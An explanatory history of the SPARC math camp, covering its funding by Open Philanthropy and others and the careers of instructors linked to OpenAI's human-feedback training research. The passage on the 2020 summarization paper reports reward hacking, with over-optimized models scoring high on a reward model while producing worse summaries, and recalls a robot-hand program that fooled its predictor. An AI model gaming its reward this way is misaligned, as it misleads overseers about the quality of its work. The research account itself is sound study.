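SPARC stayed with CFAR for at least three years longer than ESPR did. CFAR was its fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that takes in money and employs staff for a project with no legal standing of its own. In practice, the camp already had its own team. In its 2018 *May Newsletter*, CFAR promised the camp "support and manpower", which suggests that CFAR saw it as somebody else's project.

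| Award date | Funder | Amount | Grantee named |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $304,000 over two years | CFAR |
| January 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $560,000 over two years | CFAR |
| April 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | $15,000 | SPARC |
| August 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $700,000 over two years | CFAR |
| August 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $180,000 | SPARC |

Open Philanthropy made four grants totaling $1,744,000. For the 2018 renewal, it only referred readers to its reasons from 2016, although by then it could have looked at what the earliest students were doing.

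The smallest grant, $15,000 toward several SPARC projects, came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI safety and other long-run risks. In the fund's *May 2021* (2021), its manager Oliver Habryka wrote that SPARC had got some of the world's most promising high school students, including several IMO gold medalists, interested in the long-term future. He added that it had done well in surveys that asked leading people in effective altruism how they became involved.

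This is better evidence than Open Philanthropy had in 2016, because it concerns what former students went on to do. But a survey of people who joined a movement can't show how many of SPARC's students didn't join, or how many would have joined without the camp.

Habryka also had doubts. The pandemic had made it hard for SPARC to operate, and he had "a vague sense that some parts of the program have gotten worse". This didn't surprise him, since few of the founders were still involved. He said he hadn't looked into it and probably wouldn't for such a small grant. His impression fits what is known of the founders' careers, since Christiano, for example, was starting ARC that year.

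The pandemic may also explain a gap in the funding. *Center for Applied Rationality* (2022), a grant notice from Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funding partner, describes the $700,000 as following the support from 2018. If there were no other grants in between, the 2018 grant lasted more than four years, although it was meant for two.

By 2022 the foundation clearly viewed the camp differently from its host, CFAR. In February 2020 it had made CFAR an exit grant of $375,000, a last payment to help an organization adjust to losing its support. Two and a half years later it gave CFAR nearly twice as much, all of it for SPARC. The foundation now said it hoped students would take up ideas from effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a moral priority.

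### On its own

SPARC probably separated from CFAR between August 2022, when Open Philanthropy was still paying CFAR, and August 2024, when Open Philanthropy named SPARC itself as the recipient. The 2021 grant doesn't show that they separated earlier, because the Long-Term Future Fund often listed projects by name even when another charity handled the money. It is unclear from the 2024 grant whether SPARC is now a registered charity or has found a new sponsor.

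The $180,000 was an exit grant too, and Open Philanthropy gave no reason for ending its support. SPARC has since turned to quantitative trading firms, which use mathematics and computing to trade in financial markets. It had $120,000 from them for 2026, according to its appeal on Manifund for extra money to support students' own projects during and after the camp. The staff wrote that they would like to avoid having these firms as their only sponsors.

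The staff estimated that a session cost between $100,000 and $150,000. For thirty students over eleven days, that is about $303 to $450 per student per day. The trading firms' money would cover a session at the low estimate but fall $30,000 short at the high one.

Even the high figure is less than half of the $350,000 a year that Open Philanthropy provided from 2022. The earlier money may also have paid for things besides a single summer session, such as salaries, events for former students or SPARC's share of WARP, but there is no public breakdown.

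One of Open Philanthropy's goals in 2016 was to make SPARC less dependent on the volunteers who ran it. Four of the five people it named then have since moved on to other work. The camp has continued without them, but it still depends on a small group. The staff wrote in 2026 that if SPARC ever closes, the most likely reason is that its instructors have left for other projects. They don't expect this to happen in the next few years.

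## Other instructors, counselors and guest speakers

At least six people besides the founders have taught at SPARC or looked after its students: Nisan Stiennon, Chelsea Voss, John Schulman, Michael Webb, Ofer Grossman and Evan Chen. Stiennon, Voss and Schulman all worked at OpenAI. While there, Stiennon and Voss co-wrote a paper with Christiano that helped turn his work on human preferences into a practical way to train language models.

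### Nisan Stiennon and Chelsea Voss

Stiennon was a counselor at the first session in 2012, according to his *ESP Biography* from Stanford ESP, where volunteers teach classes for high school students. He was then a doctoral student in mathematics. Critch named him as an instructor for 2013. In April of that year, Stiennon also taught a class at Stanford called "Steel men and Turing tests", which would have fit in well at SPARC. Students argued with people they really disagreed with, switched sides to test whether they understood the other view, and practiced repairing their opponents' arguments instead of refuting them.

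The Stiennon who later worked at OpenAI is the same person. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Nisan Stiennon*, he finished a Stanford doctorate in 2013 in algebraic topology, which uses algebra to study shapes. The Stanford volunteer had taught a class on that subject in 2010. He worked as an engineer on YouTube's recommendation system from 2014 to 2018, then joined OpenAI's alignment team, where he trained language models to summarize articles and whole books.

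In 2021 he turned to game theory, with a grant from the Center on Long-Term Risk. By 2022 he was at Berkeley's CHAI, studying how people and machines cooperate, compete and bargain. His adviser there was Critch, who had run the Berkeley seminar with him in 2011. The institute's biography doesn't go past this period.

On a personal blog, Voss mentions having been an instructor at SPARC but doesn't give a year. The blog describes Voss's work as of fall 2016, so the teaching was probably in 2016 or earlier. Voss finished a bachelor's degree in computer science at MIT in 2015 and a master's in 2016, and also taught for the American biology and computing olympiads. In fall 2016, Voss worked at Wave, a company that makes it cheaper to send money to and within developing countries.

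Voss was at OpenAI by 2020. Voss's *Publications* page lists several papers on what the parts of an image-recognition network do. Some were written with Chris Olah, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Steinhardt, Christiano and others. The page also lists OpenAI's announcements of DALL·E 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The list ends in September 2023.

### The summarization paper

Stiennon, Voss and Christiano all worked on a paper about summarizing posts on the discussion site Reddit. Stiennon is listed first by chance, because the team put four of the main authors in random order. Christiano led the team, and Voss worked on the project full time for most of its duration.

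In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues began by training models built like GPT-3 to imitate the short summaries that Reddit users write of their own posts. Training by imitation treats an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym as the same sort of error, and the model learns from bad summaries as well as good ones.

The team therefore paid people to read a post and choose the better of two summaries. They used almost 65,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each summary a score. The rule connecting scores to choices comes from Christiano's 2017 paper. It predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer a summary that scores one point higher than the other.

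The reward model's error on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the summary the person chose. If the model gave one summary a 73% probability, the error is 0.31 when the person picks that summary and 1.31 when they pick the other. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average error.

The summarizing model then practiced writing summaries that the reward model would score highly. It learned through PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI had published in 2017. But the score was only part of its reward, which was

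R = r − β log(p_new / p_old)

Here r is the reward model's score for a summary. The fraction compares how likely the new model is to write that summary with how likely the original imitator was. If the new model is ten times as likely as the imitator to write a summary, the penalty is 2.3β. The researchers choose β to make the penalty stricter or looser. The penalty keeps the model from drifting into strange text that the reward model wasn't trained on and can't score reliably. It also makes the model less likely to always write in one way.

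People preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate, the figure was 43%. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better than both. Its summaries tended to be longer, which may have helped it, but people still preferred them about 65% of the time after the team adjusted for length. It also wrote good summaries of news articles, although its summarization training had used only Reddit posts.

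To test the method's limits, the team also trained several summarizers against an early version of the reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties for straying from the original summarizer. People liked the summaries more after a little training, but much more training made them worse even as their predicted quality rose. Eventually, the reward model tended to score the summaries that people liked less higher than the ones they preferred. The 2017 experiment with the robot hand had shown the same weakness, when the program learned to get high scores from the predictor without doing the task.

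Much of the progress came from managing the paid workers who judged the summaries. Ziegler, Stiennon, Christiano and colleagues had already tried to train language models this way in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Their summarizer mostly copied sentences from the original text. The workers liked that, but the researchers often disagreed with them about which summaries were good. For the 2020 paper, the team gave the workers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their judgments. The workers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

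The comparison with imitation isn't entirely fair, because the imitating models learned from whatever Reddit users had written, while the feedback took thousands of hours of paid work. Stiennon and colleagues said they couldn't afford to collect as many high-quality human summaries for a model to imitate. The experiment shows that feedback beats imitating ordinary Reddit summaries, but not that it is the best use of the money. OpenAI soon applied the same basic steps beyond summaries, using them for InstructGPT in 2022.

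### John Schulman

Schulman taught a class called "Optimization" in 2016 or 2017. Davey gives only the title. The class may have been about the mathematics of finding the best solution to a problem, which is close to Schulman's research, or it may have been about running one's life, since Chen credits the camp with an interest in "optimizing life in general".

Schulman studied physics at Caltech and tried neuroscience at Berkeley before earning a doctorate in computer science there, according to *John Schulman*, a biography from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. He co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, so he was already there when he taught at SPARC.

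He led the creation of ChatGPT. From 2022 to 2024 he co-led OpenAI's post-training team, which turns a model trained to predict text into a useful assistant. Both jobs built on the kind of training that Christiano, Stiennon and Voss had worked on.

In 2024 Schulman left for Anthropic to work on aligning language models. The Stanford biography still lists him there, but in early 2025 he became chief scientist of Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. In a September podcast, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) introduced Schulman and two others as researchers at "openish companies". This description fits Thinking Machines better than Anthropic, so Schulman was probably still at the startup.

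### Michael Webb

Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Michael Webb*, identifies the Michael Webb who taught at SPARC as a Stanford doctoral student with a $76,318 grant from the Future of Life Institute to study the economics of AI. Kumar lists two SPARC classes, "Long-Term thinking about AI" and "Automation and AI". Davey gives a single title, "Long-Term Thinking on AI and Automization", which looks like a combination of the two. Kumar's page came out two months after the 2016 session, so Webb most likely taught that year.

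The institute was therefore paying for Webb's research as well as supporting the camp. Webb was studying how to set taxes and subsidies over time to do the most for people's welfare if machines take over more work. More people may then need support, and the money has to come from those who are still productive, but taxing them more heavily gives them less reason to work on the next improvement.

While still a student, Webb also studied whether researchers are becoming less productive. They are, according to *In Conversation With Michael Webb*, a notice for a talk at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. By August 2023 he had worked as an economist at DeepMind, at Stanford and for the British government. That month he was a guest on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization.

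In *Michael Webb on whether AI will soon cause job loss*, an interview that Rodriguez, Moore and colleagues (2023) published with a transcript, Webb compared the jobs that different technologies could affect most. These were low-paid jobs for robots, middle-paid jobs for software and well-paid jobs for AI, with a peak for AI around the 88th percentile of pay. A later OpenAI study of GPT-4 used a different method and found nearly the same pattern.

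Webb did not conclude that lawyers and accountants would soon be out of work. Inventors had automated the telephone switchboard by 1892, but the number of human operators kept rising until about 1920, because converting a small rural exchange cost a lot and saved the wages of perhaps one person. He also expected doctors and lawyers to use their professional bodies to slow automation. These are good reasons to expect delay, but the switchboard may be a poor guide to the speed of AI because installing software doesn't require rewiring a building.

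At the time of the interview he was starting Quantum Leap, an organization meant to help people become experts faster in fields that matter for the world's biggest problems. That work is closer to SPARC's purpose than the rest of his career.

### Students who came back

Chen and Grossman both attended SPARC as students and later worked there, like the two instructors from 2019 whom CFAR didn't name.

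Chen returned as a junior counselor in 2015. In *Things SPARC*, he estimated that about a quarter of the life skills he used regularly came from the camp. He learned some game theory there and came to see high college tuition as a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. He also learned to look for activities where the loss is fixed but the gain might be enormous, and to record his ideas in an outlining program, because people can hold only a few things in mind at once.

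He thought outsiders underestimated the effect of the other students. Math contests had given him friends who thought it was cool to work on hard problems, and SPARC gave him friends who examined how they lived. Many of the social skills classes made no lasting impression on him. In the note he added in 2018, he warned readers to take the whole account "with a grain of salt".

Chen has since become a well-known coach of olympiad students, rather than going into AI safety like some other SPARC staff. He wrote a textbook on olympiad geometry and founded OTIS, a training program for contestants.

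Grossman had joined the staff by 2018, when Zhang credited him with the idea of making half of the 2017 classes optional. The Hertz Foundation's *Ofer Grossman* lists him as an instructor. He was born in Israel, moved to the United States at twelve and competed for Israel at the IMO. He did his doctorate in theoretical computer science at MIT on a Hertz fellowship, which Steinhardt also had.

Much of Grossman's research was about algorithms that make random choices. If a problem has several right answers, such an algorithm may give a different one each time. He worked on "pseudo-deterministic" algorithms, which use randomness but nearly always return the same answer. One of his results was about primitive roots, numbers whose powers leave every possible nonzero remainder when divided by a given prime. Both 3 and 5 are primitive roots for the prime 7, so a simple random search might return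 3 on one run and 5 on the next. Grossman's algorithm would almost always return the same one.

He now runs Advanced Math Tutoring, a company he founded to match strong olympiad students with tutors. Chen has also made a career of helping students like the ones SPARC admits.

### Guest speakers

Davey's 2018 interview mentions speakers from universities, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, Dropbox and the question-and-answer site Quora, but names only Albert Ni of Dropbox. The staff's 2026 appeal on Manifund listed talks by people from Anthropic, the payments company Stripe and the investment firm Citadel. Both lists are only samples, and a camp seeking donations has reason to mention its most impressive visitors.

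Giving a talk at SPARC is a much weaker tie to the camp than teaching there. But speakers can matter to students, and SPARC promises students frequent chances to meet them. Open Philanthropy's visits matter because it was funding the camp and hoped students would learn about effective altruism. Davey doesn't report who came from the foundation or what they talked about, so there is no way to tell whether they were promoting its causes.

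Citadel's visit may also be connected to sponsorship. The camp's 2026 sponsors were quantitative trading firms, but the staff didn't name them, and Citadel may not have been one of them.

### The staff in 2026

The 2026 staff have more varied jobs than the people who started the camp. The five instructors planned for 2013, including Zhang, were all working on doctorates in mathematics or computer science. Zhang's colleagues now include employees of MATS, Hudson River Trading and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models. Others are graduate students in natural language processing (getting computers to work with human language), biostatistics and political science.

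In 2026, the camp's AI safety classes have instructors who have worked at MATS and at BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. Neither organization existed when SPARC began. In 2012, the Singularity Institute hoped the camp would lead young mathematicians toward AI safety, a field that then had very few jobs.

A former Jane Street trader teaches the class on financial markets. Critch fits that description, but so do many other people. The appeal names nobody on the staff except Zhang, so it doesn't show whether any of the other early instructors still teach there.

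SPARC describes itself on its website as a registered nonprofit, so its staff no longer need CFAR to handle the camp's money. Open Philanthropy's 2024 grant had left this unclear.
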